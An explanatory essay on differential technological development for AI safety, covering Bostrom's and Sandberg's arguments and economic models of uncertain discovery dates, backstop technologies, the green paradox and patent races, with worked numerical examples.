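# Differential technological development: can AI safety research be timed to arrive before dangerous capabilities?

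## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by developing protective technologies sooner, dangerous ones later, or both. For artificial intelligence (AI), this means finding working safety techniques before developers build systems that could do catastrophic harm. A safety technique here is any method that lowers the chance that an AI system of a given capability causes serious harm, where capability means what the system can do, whether or not it is safe. But nobody knows in advance when a discovery will come, and it is far from obvious that money or planning can change the date by much.

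The term "differential technological development" comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Nielsen, 2024), but the practice is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds what may be the earliest case among the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggressive war impractical.

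### Bostrom's argument from leaky bans

In that paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. He limited this claim to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that require no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a destructive machine that copies itself in the wild. Because people can still affect how fast each technology develops and, potentially, the order in which technologies arrive, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

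His examples came from outside AI. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to arrive early, and biological weapons to arrive as late as possible. In advanced nanotechnology, which would build structures atom by atom, he wanted defences in place before many powers had the means to attack, because a secret is extremely hard to contain once many share it.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added a more general premise, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the relevant passages. Bostrom observed that scientists use a similar argument to resist funding cuts, saying that if they don't do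 the work, somebody else will. He replied that even if a technology is certain to come, its effects depend on when it comes, who builds it and in what circumstances, and funding can change all of those.

Bostrom also noticed that hardly anyone raises the futility objection, that others will do the work anyway, against an *increase* in funding, though it should apply there too. He suspected self-serving bias, but he also offered a more charitable explanation. An invention may bring a small benefit to the country that sponsors it and a larger harm to everybody, and a country that expects the harm to come regardless may as well take the benefit. The futility objection also creates a problem for supporters of safety research who think that rivals would make up for a cut in capability research. They have to explain why other researchers would not eventually have done the safety work that a new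 grant pays for.

The conjecture concerns the very long run. Sandberg concedes that it cannot be strictly true, since a civilisation with finite time and matter will leave even some fairly simple machines unbuilt, but he thinks it holds for significant capabilities that somebody wants. It does not determine when those capabilities arrive, which can be long after they become feasible. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but builders did not complete most of it until 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts.

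Sandberg's survey of past bans mostly supports Bostrom's pessimism. He found none that was completely effective. Restrictions held best where the equipment was large and visible, where few people wanted the technology, or where one authority could decide and enforce. They failed where the technology was cheap, easy to copy and in strong demand, as with the United States' attempt to limit the spread of encryption in the 1990s. But a restriction that fails to prevent a technology can still delay it. The same reasoning lies behind recent calls for pacing, which means slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence and proposes delaying it to 2040.

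### Whether to hurry or wait

Bostrom's original proposal, in 2002, put superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies to develop early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that once it existed it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defences against them. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

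Whether delaying a technology makes the world safer depends on which of two kinds of risk is larger. State risk grows with the time the world spends at a given level of capability. Each year with nuclear weapons and no reliable protection against them, for example, adds to the total. Step risk comes with each advance to a higher level, whenever it happens. Faster progress is safer if state risk is larger, while delay helps if step risk is larger and someone uses the extra time to prepare.

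By 2014 Bostrom judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to his book, this was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. Sandberg leaves the question open but sets out the opposing case, that the longer the world goes without safe superintelligence, the longer it stays exposed to other dangers, so it should move cautiously but quickly. These positions imply opposite approaches to AI capability, but both support developing safety techniques early.

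### Which technologies to speed up

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to make the idea usable for ordinary research policy. (The other authors were Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg himself, so Sandberg's chapter elaborates the paper and is no independent check on it.) Their model case is climate policy, where the advancement of low-emission technologies showed that relative timing can limit a harm. Against risk-increasing technologies they set three sorts of protection, which Sandberg's chapter defines:

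- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture on a fossil-fuel power plant is one; the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon against unauthorised use, is another.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm and leave the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's example is seat belts and airbags, which shows how blurred the border can be, since carmakers build both into the car. Bostrom's vaccines are a cleaner case.
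- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

Most AI safety research falls under safety technologies. Sandberg's example is alignment, which means trying to design a system whose motivations make it behave well. He thinks disaster would be likely if powerful AI came before any method of ensuring its safety. This research produces methods more than devices. In the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues saw merit in a definition of technology broad enough to include methods, techniques and the design of institutions.

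Sandbrink et al. attach two conditions to changing the order in which technologies arrive. Somebody must be able to foresee or identify what a technology will do, and to shift its timing relative to others. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable", a modest claim that became more modest with revision. The first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), presented a "principle" and argued that it could help even late in a harmful technology's spread. In the December 2023 revision, the principle became a "consideration", one lens among several and no substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), drops the old name and keeps both conditions.

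People have misjudged the effects of new technologies in some famous cases. Hiram Maxim predicted that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier where the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology (such as the energy of a nuclear reaction), where improvement is incremental, or where the technology spreads slowly. For example, he considers it foreseeable that larger language models would enable new kinds of scam. Yet he warns that the strategy is poorly suited to general-purpose technologies, of which AI is an extreme example, because their effects are many and hard to predict.

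Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because a superpower in an arms race paid for both. He prefers the example of solar power, which had decades of persistent support before it boomed. The price of a solar module fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total shipped. Solar developers, however, were improving a device that already worked. Sandberg says research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing technical core, while entirely new tools may take too long or fail. How far AI safety has such a core is debatable.

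He gives one good reason to prefer speeding up protective technologies to slowing down risky ones. Holding back a risky technology requires nearly every capable group to abstain, and the more groups there are, the more likely one of them is to misjudge the danger and go ahead. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, so it can still be built even if several others wrongly turn it down.

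### What it means for safety to come "first"

People who want safety first may want a safety technique to arrive earlier. They may want it to arrive longer before the dangerous capability or, if it must come late, sooner after it. Or they may want researchers to know more about safety at each level of capability, regardless of the date. One policy can advance some of these goals and set back the rest.

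Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in year 10 without intervention. A complete safety technique requires twelve research results, and safety researchers produce one a year, so they complete it in year 12. Three policies would change this schedule. A general boost to AI research brings the dangerous capability forward to year 6 and raises safety researchers' output to one and a half results a year. A slowdown delays the capability to year 15, but safety researchers then have only weaker systems to study, so they produce four results every five years. The third policy leaves capability alone and moves safety funding from the complete technique to partial measures, which are easier to achieve. Researchers then have eleven results by year 10, but the twelfth is delayed to year 14.

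| Policy | Dangerous capability | Complete technique | Gap | Results in hand when the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years late | 10 |
| General boost | Year 6 | Year 8 | 2 years late | 9 |
| Slowdown | Year 15 | Year 15 | None | 12 |
| Partial measures | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years late | 11 |

The boost brings the technique four years sooner but leaves the world slightly worse prepared. The slowdown delays the discovery by three years and closes the gap. Partial measures do badly on both date and gap, but researchers know more when the danger arrives. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether eleven results give most of the protection of twelve or none of it.

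If the date of a dangerous capability doesn't change, developing a safety technique earlier improves the gap between them. But a policy that moves both dates can bring the technique forward without improving the gap. In AI, even a programme devoted only to safety can move both dates through spillover, which is when progress in one line of research also advances another. For example, safety work can make systems more capable.

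### Terms for uncertain dates

In models of these choices, used by economists and others, a date is exogenous if it is set outside the model and the actors can't affect it, and endogenous if their choices change it. A planner can try to bring forward an endogenous discovery date but can only adapt to an exogenous one. The discovery date of a safety technique is the day, uncertain beforehand, on which somebody has found it and people can use it. The second condition matters because adoption can be slow. Sandberg reports that after the United States mandated permissive action links, the armed forces resisted them and lagged for years in fitting them.

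Models usually express the uncertainty as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If a discovery with a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year has not happened by the start of a year, it has roughly a one in ten chance of happening during that year. Catastrophes have hazard rates too, and a funder wants to raise the discovery hazard and lower the catastrophe hazard. Safety productivity is the amount by which a given quantity of safety research lowers the catastrophe hazard.

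A project's counterfactual advance is how much earlier a discovery arrives than it would have without the project. Suppose a laboratory wins a grant and finds a technique after five years, while another group was on course to find it six months later. The grant advanced the discovery by six months, although its report will accurately describe five years of work and a success.

In resource economics, a backstop is a technology that ends a scarcity once it arrives, as a cheap and unlimited source of energy would end dependence on oil. In the models of AI risk, it is a safety solution that would end the danger, or nearly end it. If such a solution is coming, the timing problem is simply to survive until it arrives. But if safety consists of many partial techniques, each fitted to the systems of its day, there is no single date after which the danger is over.

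For AI safety, then, Bostrom's proposal depends on facts that his argument cannot establish: whether money can make a safety discovery happen earlier, how much earlier if other groups are searching for the same thing and might find it soon afterwards, and whether there is a single discovery to wait for.

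## Models of a discovery with a random date

Economists faced a version of this timing problem in the 1970s. The world depended on oil, which would eventually run out, and people hoped to replace it with a "backstop" technology such as nuclear fusion. Goeschl and Perino's *On Backstops and Boomerangs* (2007) traces the study of backstops to William Nordhaus's work in 1973. Numerical studies at the time usually assumed that the backstop would arrive on a known date. In 1974 Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal made the date random and asked how fast an economy should use up its resource in the meantime.

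### Using oil while waiting for a substitute

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, developed the idea into a more general model. An economy starts with a fixed stock of oil that costs nothing to extract. On a random date, an inventor finds a perfect substitute, which producers can then make in unlimited amounts at a known cost per unit. Research goes on in the background, but the discovery date is exogenous.

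The owner of a barrel can sell it today and put the money in bonds, or keep it and sell later. If no invention is possible, keeping the barrel pays as well as selling it only when the price of oil rises at the rate of interest, a rule that goes back to Harold Hotelling in 1931. A possible invention makes keeping it riskier, because the price will fall on the day the substitute appears. To make up for this, the price has to rise faster for as long as the substitute is missing. Write r for the interest rate, h for the discovery hazard, p for the present price and f for the price to which oil would fall. The price must then grow at the rate

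r + h × (1 − f/p)

Suppose interest is 4 per cent and the discovery hazard is 10 per cent a year. If the invention would halve the price of oil, the price has to rise by 9 per cent a year until the discovery. If the invention would make oil worthless, which is the case Dasgupta and Heal had studied, the price has to rise by 14 per cent a year, the interest rate plus the whole hazard. Treating the possible discovery as a simple addition to the discount rate, the rate at which people mark down future benefits, is correct only in this second case. In every other case the right addition is smaller, and it changes as the stock of oil runs down.

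If the price has to rise faster, it must also start lower, or owners could not sell the whole stock. So merely expecting an invention leads people to use more oil in the early years, perhaps decades before anyone invents anything.

Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, give a rule that covers catastrophes as well as inventions. The hazard of the event raises a planner's discount rate and adds to each year's benefits a term equal to the hazard multiplied by the value of whatever remains after the event. If nothing of value remains and nobody's choices affect the hazard, only the higher discount rate matters, and the planner has a reason to use the resource sooner. But if heavier use raises the hazard of a catastrophe, the planner has a reason to conserve, because restraint tends to delay the catastrophe.

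Farzin (1984), in *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a higher discount rate does not always speed up depletion when extraction and the production of the substitute require capital. The effect also depends on the size of the stock. Dasgupta and Stiglitz avoided this complication by assuming that extraction is free.

### Why an average date is a poor guide

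It is tempting to replace an uncertain date with a best guess and plan around that. Dasgupta and Stiglitz proved that no single date gives the right plan. If the date is certain and the stock is small, the best plan uses up the last barrel on the very day the substitute arrives. If the date is random, the best plan always keeps some oil back, since otherwise the economy might find itself with neither oil nor substitute. (This depends on assuming that people would pay almost any price for the last few barrels.)

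The direction of the error depends on the size of the stock. If the economy has plenty of oil, an invention that comes sooner than expected changes nothing, because people keep using the cheap oil first, while one that comes late causes a shortage. A planner should therefore conserve more than the average date would suggest. With very little oil, the result can reverse. Saving another barrel for a late invention causes more hardship when people are already short, so uncertainty can justify using oil *faster* at the start, provided demand still responds enough to price when prices are high. This result surprised the two economists, and they urged caution. They had assumed a constant discovery hazard, which does not allow the uncertainty to change without the average changing too, and they weren't sure the average was the right date to compare with.

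In the model, an invention can also come too early. After the discovery, oil owners undercut the makers of the substitute until the oil runs out, so the invention goes unused until then. A planner who could choose the date and had to pay more for an earlier discovery would choose a later date.

This led Dasgupta and Stiglitz to reinterpret an episode in English history. Deforestation in the 16th century came before the switch to coal, and historians usually inferred that the timber shortage had led people to improve coal mining. In the model, however, people start using the substitute only after they have exhausted the resource, even if the invention came first. Better mining methods, or the expectation of them, may have persuaded landowners that forests were no longer worth renewing. Deforestation would come before the switch to coal in either case, so the order of the two doesn't show whether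 scarcity led to the invention. Anyone who searches the history of technology for proof that need speeds up protective discoveries has the same difficulty.

### Paying for an earlier date

A funder of safety research hopes to influence when a discovery arrives, which nobody in these models can do. Other models, including the one in Kamien and Schwartz's *Optimal exhaustible resource depletion with endogenous technical change* (1978), make technical progress depend on choices inside the model, usually by letting research spending raise the discovery hazard.

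With a constant hazard, the average wait is one divided by the hazard, so equal increases in the hazard save less and less time. Going from 5 to 10 per cent a year shortens the average wait from 20 years to 10, but another five points shorten it only to about 6.7 years. The savings shrink even if each five-point increase requires the same resources, and in practice later increases may well require more.

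A funder also has to decide when to begin. *On Research-and-Development Timing Under Uncertainty* (Hung and Quyen, 1993) treats the start of research as a choice, but the breakthrough is still a random event. According to *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?* (Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues, 2015), the 1993 paper showed that uncertainty can, under some conditions, delay the start of research and speed up resource use. In one version of the problem in *R & D Timing, Innovation and Resource Depletion Under Uncertainty* (Hung and Quyen, 1994), a planner pays for the whole research programme at once and then waits for an invention whose properties are known in advance.

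When the time to discovery is random, there are reasons to start research both later and earlier. An early start risks paying for an invention that sits unused if research succeeds quickly, while a late start risks a shortage if research takes very long. Which reason is stronger depends on whether being early or being late does more harm. For a safety technique that prevents a catastrophe, being late could do vastly more harm, so the case for delay looks much weaker than it does for oil.

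Research can produce inventions of varying quality, not just success or failure. *Research and Development of a Backstop Energy Technology in a Growing Economy* (Spulber, 1980) models a planner who reviews the results at regular intervals and stops once an invention reaches a minimum quality. That minimum depends on how much of the resource and how much capital the economy has left, and on the state of basic science. The discovery date therefore depends partly on the quality the planner is willing to accept.

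Webster and colleagues studied what to do after disappointing results. Solyndra, an American maker of solar panels, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving $539 million in government-guaranteed loans, and critics concluded that public money for solar research was a waste. The paper compares two clean technologies that can replace each other, one cheaper today and the other with a small chance of a very large improvement. A planner should spend more on the expensive technology if either that chance or the possible improvement is larger. When large improvements are rare, most attempts give below-average results, so a few poor ones are weak evidence that the research is hopeless. It is less settled whether uncertainty by itself justifies more research. Webster and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Baker and Adu-Bonnah, in which the answer depends on the type of technology, and a 2009 model by Bosetti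 and Tavoni, in which greater uncertainty always raises the best level of spending.

A government might instead regulate the harmful activity and expect the restriction to stimulate the search for a replacement. *Optimal Extraction of a Polluting Nonrenewable Resource* (2012) models this for oil, with a ceiling on total pollution and a clean replacement that arrives sooner if society spends more on research. A strict ceiling makes it costlier to rely on oil alone, which raises the value of having the replacement soon. But it also slows extraction, so the oil lasts longer and the replacement is needed later. The paper finds that a strict ceiling brings the replacement forward only if the initial stock of oil is large. If the stock is small, the best plan under regulation spends less on research and gets the replacement later than it would without regulation.

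The same two forces could appear in AI. A limit on capability might increase spending on safety if developers needed better safety techniques to get permission to go further, or reduce it if funders concluded that the danger was now far off. The oil model doesn't show which would happen, but it does show that we can't assume a slowdown would leave safety research unaffected.

### The green paradox

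Oil owners who expect a substitute to reduce the value of their reserves would rather sell now, so a policy meant to bring clean energy sooner can increase carbon emissions in the short run. Economists call this the green paradox, after work by Hans-Werner Sinn in 2008 that built on an earlier paper with Ngo Van Long.

Van der Ploeg (2018), in *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox*, combined this with a random breakthrough. In the model, a single company owns the oil, and a breakthrough that cuts the cost of renewable energy arrives with a constant hazard. His numerical example uses an interest rate of 4 per cent, a discovery hazard of 10 per cent a year and a cost reduction of four fifths. The company extracts its remaining oil at 15.5 per cent a year before the breakthrough. Afterwards, with the uncertainty gone, the rate drops to 8 per cent, the same as if no breakthrough had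 ever been possible.

A subsidy for clean research speeds up extraction at first, because it raises the discovery hazard. If the hazard in the example doubles to 20 per cent, his equations give an extraction rate of nearly 20 per cent a year. But the breakthrough also tends to come sooner. With the original hazard, the company extracts on average about 61 per cent of its oil before the breakthrough. Doubling the hazard lowers this to about 50 per cent. It would have fallen to about 44 per cent if the company had not reacted to the subsidy, so the reaction cancels roughly a third of the gain.

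The climate does not benefit from that remaining gain in van der Ploeg's model, because the company still extracts the rest of its oil. A safety backstop would be different if it made later activity harmless, because then only activity before the discovery would matter. With these numbers, faster discovery would still help, though less than a planner who ignored the reaction would expect.

Van der Ploeg also found a second reaction that can offset the green paradox. Companies have to pay to explore for oil before they can extract it, and they explore less if they expect a breakthrough. They then extract their oil faster, but from smaller reserves. The reduction in reserves is more likely to outweigh the faster extraction if exploration responds strongly to expected prices.

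Sellers do not always hurry, either. *Innovation and Natural Resources* describes a contest between a country that exports a resource and an importing country that is trying to invent a substitute. The importer cannot commit to a research plan in advance, and its effort grows over time. The paper finds that the exporter's output often falls over time while no substitute has been invented, but strategic considerations can make it rise.

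### When a better discovery may follow

Each model so far has had one backstop, and the problem ended with it. Netanyahu, Just and Olson (2005), in *Depletion of natural resources, technological uncertainty, and the adoption of technological substitutes*, modelled an existing backstop that nobody has adopted, with better ones arriving at uncertain dates. They found that the extra growth in the resource price continues after the first backstop is discovered, because owners still face the chance of a better one. It can also be rational to delay adopting the existing backstop, possibly forever, even if it would otherwise be a sound investment.

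An example with invented numbers shows why. A technique costs 100 to install and brings benefits of 8 a year. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent benefits of 8 a year are worth 200 today, so the technique is worth installing. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody finds a free replacement that makes the technique useless. This hazard adds to the discount rate, as it did for oil that an invention would make worthless. The benefits are now worth only 8/0.09, or about 89, which is less than the cost of installation, so it is better to wait. If each new technique has a successor in prospect, the same calculation can favour waiting every time.

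If the benefits were 12 a year, they would be worth about 133, and the user should install the technique at once even though it will probably be replaced. This matters for AI safety, where a year without protection could do great harm. The possibility of a better technique is a good reason to delay only if the world can safely wait. Netanyahu and colleagues likewise found that the prospect of future discoveries can lead to earlier adoption and faster depletion.

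New technologies can also bring new problems. Goeschl and Perino mention HCFC-123, which does less damage to the ozone layer than the chemicals it replaces but breaks down into a toxic acid. In their model, each research project costs a fixed amount and immediately produces a new technology. With some probability this is a perfectly clean backstop, and otherwise it is a "boomerang", which brings a pollutant of its own. If the chance of a backstop is one in five, the first five projects will all fail to find one about a third of the time.

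Boomerangs are still useful in this model. Damage rises with the square of each pollutant's stock, so spreading production over several technologies reduces the total. In the long run, with output at its limit, adding a second technology halves the damage, while adding a tenth reduces it by only 10%. Goeschl and Perino found that it is best to develop one technology at a time, whenever pollution reaches a certain level, and eventually to stop, perhaps without ever finding a backstop that solves the problem completely.

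### A race between two dates

For AI, a funder wants to know whether safety will arrive before the dangerous capability. The simplest model gives each a constant discovery hazard, s for safety and c for capability, and assumes that neither affects the other. In any short period, the chance that safety arrives is proportional to s and the chance that capability arrives is proportional to c. Whichever comes first, the probability that it is safety is therefore

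s/(s + c)

If the safety discovery has a rate s of 0.05 a year and the dangerous capability has a rate c of 0.15, safety comes first with probability s/(s + c), or 25 per cent. Doubling s or halving c raises this to 40 per cent. The probability depends only on the ratio of s to c, so multiplying both rates by the same factor doesn't change it.

The two policies give the same odds that safety comes first, but they differ in how long the world waits for safety if the capability comes first. With constant hazards, time already spent searching does not shorten the average remaining wait, so it is still 1/s years.

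| Policy | Chance that safety comes first | Average time until either arrives | Average further wait for safety if capability comes first | Average time exposed, over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 5 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| Double s | 40% | 4 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| Halve c | 40% | 8 years | 20 years | 12 years |

If the capability causes a catastrophe as soon as it arrives, halving c and doubling s are equally good policies. If it creates a 5 per cent annual hazard of catastrophe until safety arrives, the probability of catastrophe is 37.5 per cent with no change, 30 per cent after halving c and 20 per cent after doubling s. Speeding up safety therefore has an advantage over slowing down capability when the danger is a state risk, although the slowdown gives the world more years before the danger begins.

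### One step or five

A constant hazard means the discovery, if it hasn't happened yet, is as likely in the twentieth year of work as in the first. This assumption might suit a single lucky insight, but it poorly describes a programme whose later stages cannot begin until the earlier ones succeed.

Two hypothetical discoveries each take 20 years on average. The first needs a single step, with a hazard of 5 per cent a year, and has a 22 per cent chance of arriving within five years. The second needs five successive steps, each with a hazard of 25 per cent a year and an average wait of four years. Its chance of arriving within five years is only about 1 per cent, because all five steps must happen in that time. If funders double every rate, the chances rise to 39 per cent for the first discovery and about 11 per cent for the second.

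Over longer periods, the comparison reverses. After 30 years at the original rates, the five-step discovery has an 87 per cent chance of having arrived, compared with 78 per cent for the one-step discovery. When there are several steps, slow ones tend to be offset by fast ones, so very early and very late dates are both less likely. Even with a good estimate of the average date, a funder cannot tell from that alone what to expect in the next few years.

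The shape of the distribution also affects which discovery is likely to arrive first. Against a capability with a hazard of 0.15 a year, the one-step safety discovery arrives first 25 per cent of the time. The five-step discovery must complete every step before the capability arrives, which has a probability of (0.25/0.40)⁵, or about 10 per cent. Doubling the rate of all five steps raises this to 27 per cent, as does halving c, the capability's hazard. Doubling the rate of only one step raises it to about 12 per cent. A grant that greatly accelerates one part of a long programme may therefore have little effect on the final date.

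On the other hand, funders can see progress in a programme with several steps. If three of the five steps are complete, the average remaining wait has fallen from 20 years to eight, and funders can plan accordingly. With a one-step discovery that has a known constant hazard, they would learn nothing from ten years of failure about when it will come.

### What carries over from oil to AI

The arithmetic of hazards still applies, since it does not depend on what people are trying to discover. So does the warning against planning for a single average date. People will also react to an expected safety discovery before it happens, but they need not react as oil owners do. Oil owners hurry to sell because the substitute will reduce the value of their oil. A safety solution might instead increase the value of powerful AI, because companies could then use it more widely and with fewer accidents.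 In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's equation, f would be higher than p, and the possible discovery would act like a lower discount rate. A developer with no rivals would then have a reason to wait. Expecting a fix could still make people careless, but that mechanism would differ from the green paradox and would need its own evidence.

Adoption may be harder for AI safety techniques than for energy substitutes. In the oil models, a substitute that costs more than oil goes unused until the oil runs out, and then everybody adopts it. An expensive safety technique could also go unused, but unsafe AI will not run out, so something else, such as regulation or liability, would have to bring the technique into use.

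Most of these models also assume that people know what the invention will do before they have it. That is reasonable for a new source of energy, which either produces electricity at a given cost or doesn't. But a safety technique may appear to work on today's systems and fail on more capable ones, so it is closer to Goeschl and Perino's boomerangs than to the perfect substitute. Two separate questions are whether there is a single backstop for AI and what happens when many groups search for one at once.

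The race formula assumes that the two dates are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Doubling s alone raises the chance that safety comes first from 25 to 40 per cent. If the same work also raises c by a third through spillover, the chance rises only to 33 per cent. If it doubles c, the chance stays at 25 per cent.

Finally, the danger may not depend on how much time passes. Tsur and Zemel distinguish a catastrophe that can strike at random in any year from one that happens when a resource falls below an unknown threshold. For example, seawater may enter a coastal aquifer once the water level falls too low. As long as the water stays at or above its lowest level so far, the hazard is zero, and for a range of levels the best policy is to hold the level constant. The random catastrophe resembles state risk and the threshold resembles step risk. If the danger from AI lies mostly in crossing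 unknown thresholds of capability, developers can avoid it by not going beyond the capabilities they have already reached safely. A late safety discovery would then delay their progress without threatening their survival.

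## What changes when many groups search at once

The race formula treats safety as a single search, but several groups may be looking for the same technique. A funder who supports one of them has to consider what the others would have found anyway. Economists studied this problem around 1980 with models of patent races, in which firms compete for an invention and the first to find it gets most of the reward.

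Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a basic version of this search. Each of n identical firms spends on research and development, which gives it its own discovery hazard. The firms' discovery dates are random and independent, and the first to succeed wins the whole prize and ends the search. Each firm chooses its spending based on what it expects the others to do. The arithmetic is simpler if every group's hazard stays fixed at h for now.

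### The advance from one more group

Independent hazards add up. With n groups searching, the combined hazard is nh and the expected wait is 1/(nh). One more group reduces the wait to 1/((n + 1)h), so its average counterfactual advance is

1/(nh) − 1/((n + 1)h) = 1/(n(n + 1)h)

Suppose h is 0.02 a year, so that a group working alone would need 50 years on average.

| Groups already searching | Expected wait | Expected wait with one more | Average advance |
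|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 2 | 25 years | 16.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 5 | 10 years | 8.3 years | 20 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 4.5 years | 5.5 months |
| 20 | 2.5 years | 2.4 years | 6 weeks |
| 50 | 1 year | 51 weeks | 1 week |

The eleventh group has one chance in eleven of finding the technique first. If it does, the technique arrives an average of five years sooner than the other ten would have found it. Otherwise, the group's work doesn't change the date. The average gain is one eleventh of five years, or the 5.5 months in the table. A funder who backs many such groups should expect most of them to have no effect on the date and a few to have a large one.

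The eleventh group shortens the expected wait by one eleventh, however long that wait is, so a crowded field can still be worth funding if the problem is hard enough. If each group's hazard were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the eleventh group would shorten the expected wait by about four and a half years.

### Removing one developer

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous capabilities. If one of two equal developers stops work, the expected delay is 25 years. It falls to 5.5 months if one of eleven stops, and to a week if one of 51 stops.

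To see what this does to the odds that safety comes first, suppose ten safety groups and ten capability developers each have a hazard of 0.02. Safety then comes first half the time. An eleventh safety group raises this to 52.4 per cent, and removing one of the ten developers raises it to 52.6 per cent. Neither does much alone. (The patent-race models also leave out any danger created by the race itself, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, build into theirs.)

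### Shared results

The formula assumes that groups learn nothing from each other, but safety researchers often publish. Suppose that a discovery takes five successive steps and that a group needs ten years on average for each, so a lone group again needs 50 years. If ten groups keep their results secret, the fastest finishes after about 22 years on average. If they publish each step immediately and all move straight on to the next, the discovery takes five years on average.

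An eleventh group would save about seven months if the groups keep their results secret and 5.5 months if they publish. Persuading ten secretive groups to publish would save 17 years. This is an extreme case, since real groups take time to absorb each other's work, but it suggests that a funder should consider encouraging publication before adding another group. Publication has a drawback if capability developers can use the same results.

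Even the news that one group has succeeded can help others do the same. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

### Duplicated approaches

Groups may also be pursuing the same idea, in which case they are likely to fail together. Suppose an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being workable, and each group pursuing a workable approach has a discovery hazard of 0.04 a year. With ten groups on one approach, the chance of a discovery within ten years is 49.1 per cent. An eleventh group on that approach raises it to 49.4 per cent. If the eleventh group instead tries a different approach with the same independent chance of working, the figure is 57.5 per cent. When existing groups share an approach, another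 group using it therefore adds almost nothing, while a group with a different idea adds much more than the basic formula implies.

Dasgupta and Maskin give a reason to expect too much duplication. Society needs only one success, no matter whose, but each researcher wants to be the one who succeeds. If a firm moves to a different approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the firm itself fails. The firm gains nothing from this benefit to society, so rivals choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin call this result, which comes from a model with two firms, tentative. Running several projects usually still makes sense because any one may fail, and they don't conclude that parallel research is wasteful.

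It is less clear whether competition makes researchers too cautious. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition can lead researchers to move too fast and take too few risks. But Dasgupta and Maskin found conditions under which competing researchers take too many.

### A precondition for everyone

A safety technique might be out of everyone's reach until there is a new mathematical tool, or a more capable system to test it on. Dasgupta and Maskin explain simultaneous discoveries partly by the fact that much of the knowledge researchers need is public, so a solution comes within reach of many groups at once.

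A funder who ignores the precondition will overestimate the value of adding another group. Suppose ten groups are expected to find a technique in five years, but four of those years are spent waiting for the precondition. An eleventh group can shorten only the last year, so it saves about one month, not the 5.5 months the funder would expect. Meeting the precondition a year earlier would bring the discovery forward by a year. But if the precondition is a more capable AI system, hurrying it also makes the danger arrive sooner.

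### How other groups respond to new money

So far we have assumed that each group's effort stays the same when another joins. In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning without lowering the cost of research, so each firm spends less. The discovery still tends to come sooner, provided firms don't react too strongly to one another, because the newcomer adds more research than the others cut.

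Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. In their model, firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. An extra rival therefore lowers a firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward, and each firm spends more.

Suppose that the cost of research rises with the square of the hazard it produces, that interest is 4 per cent, and that ten firms each choose a hazard of 0.02. When an eleventh firm enters, every firm in Loury's equations chooses a hazard about 4 per cent lower, so the advance is 3.3 months instead of the 5.5 months it would be if hazards stayed the same. In Lee and Wilde's equations, hazards rise by less than half a per cent and the advance is 5.7 months. The discouraging effect is therefore much larger than the encouraging one in this example. A safety group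 that has already hired staff on long contracts more closely resembles Loury's firms, while one that rents computing power by the month more closely resembles Lee and Wilde's.

A safety technique also differs from a patented invention because others may be able to copy it freely. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modeled firms that can vary their effort over time and earn something by imitation if they lose. With perfect patents, each firm works harder when it has more rivals. But the more an imitator can earn, the less research each firm does. Firms still do some research even when imitators earn as much as the inventor, because all of their rivals might fail.

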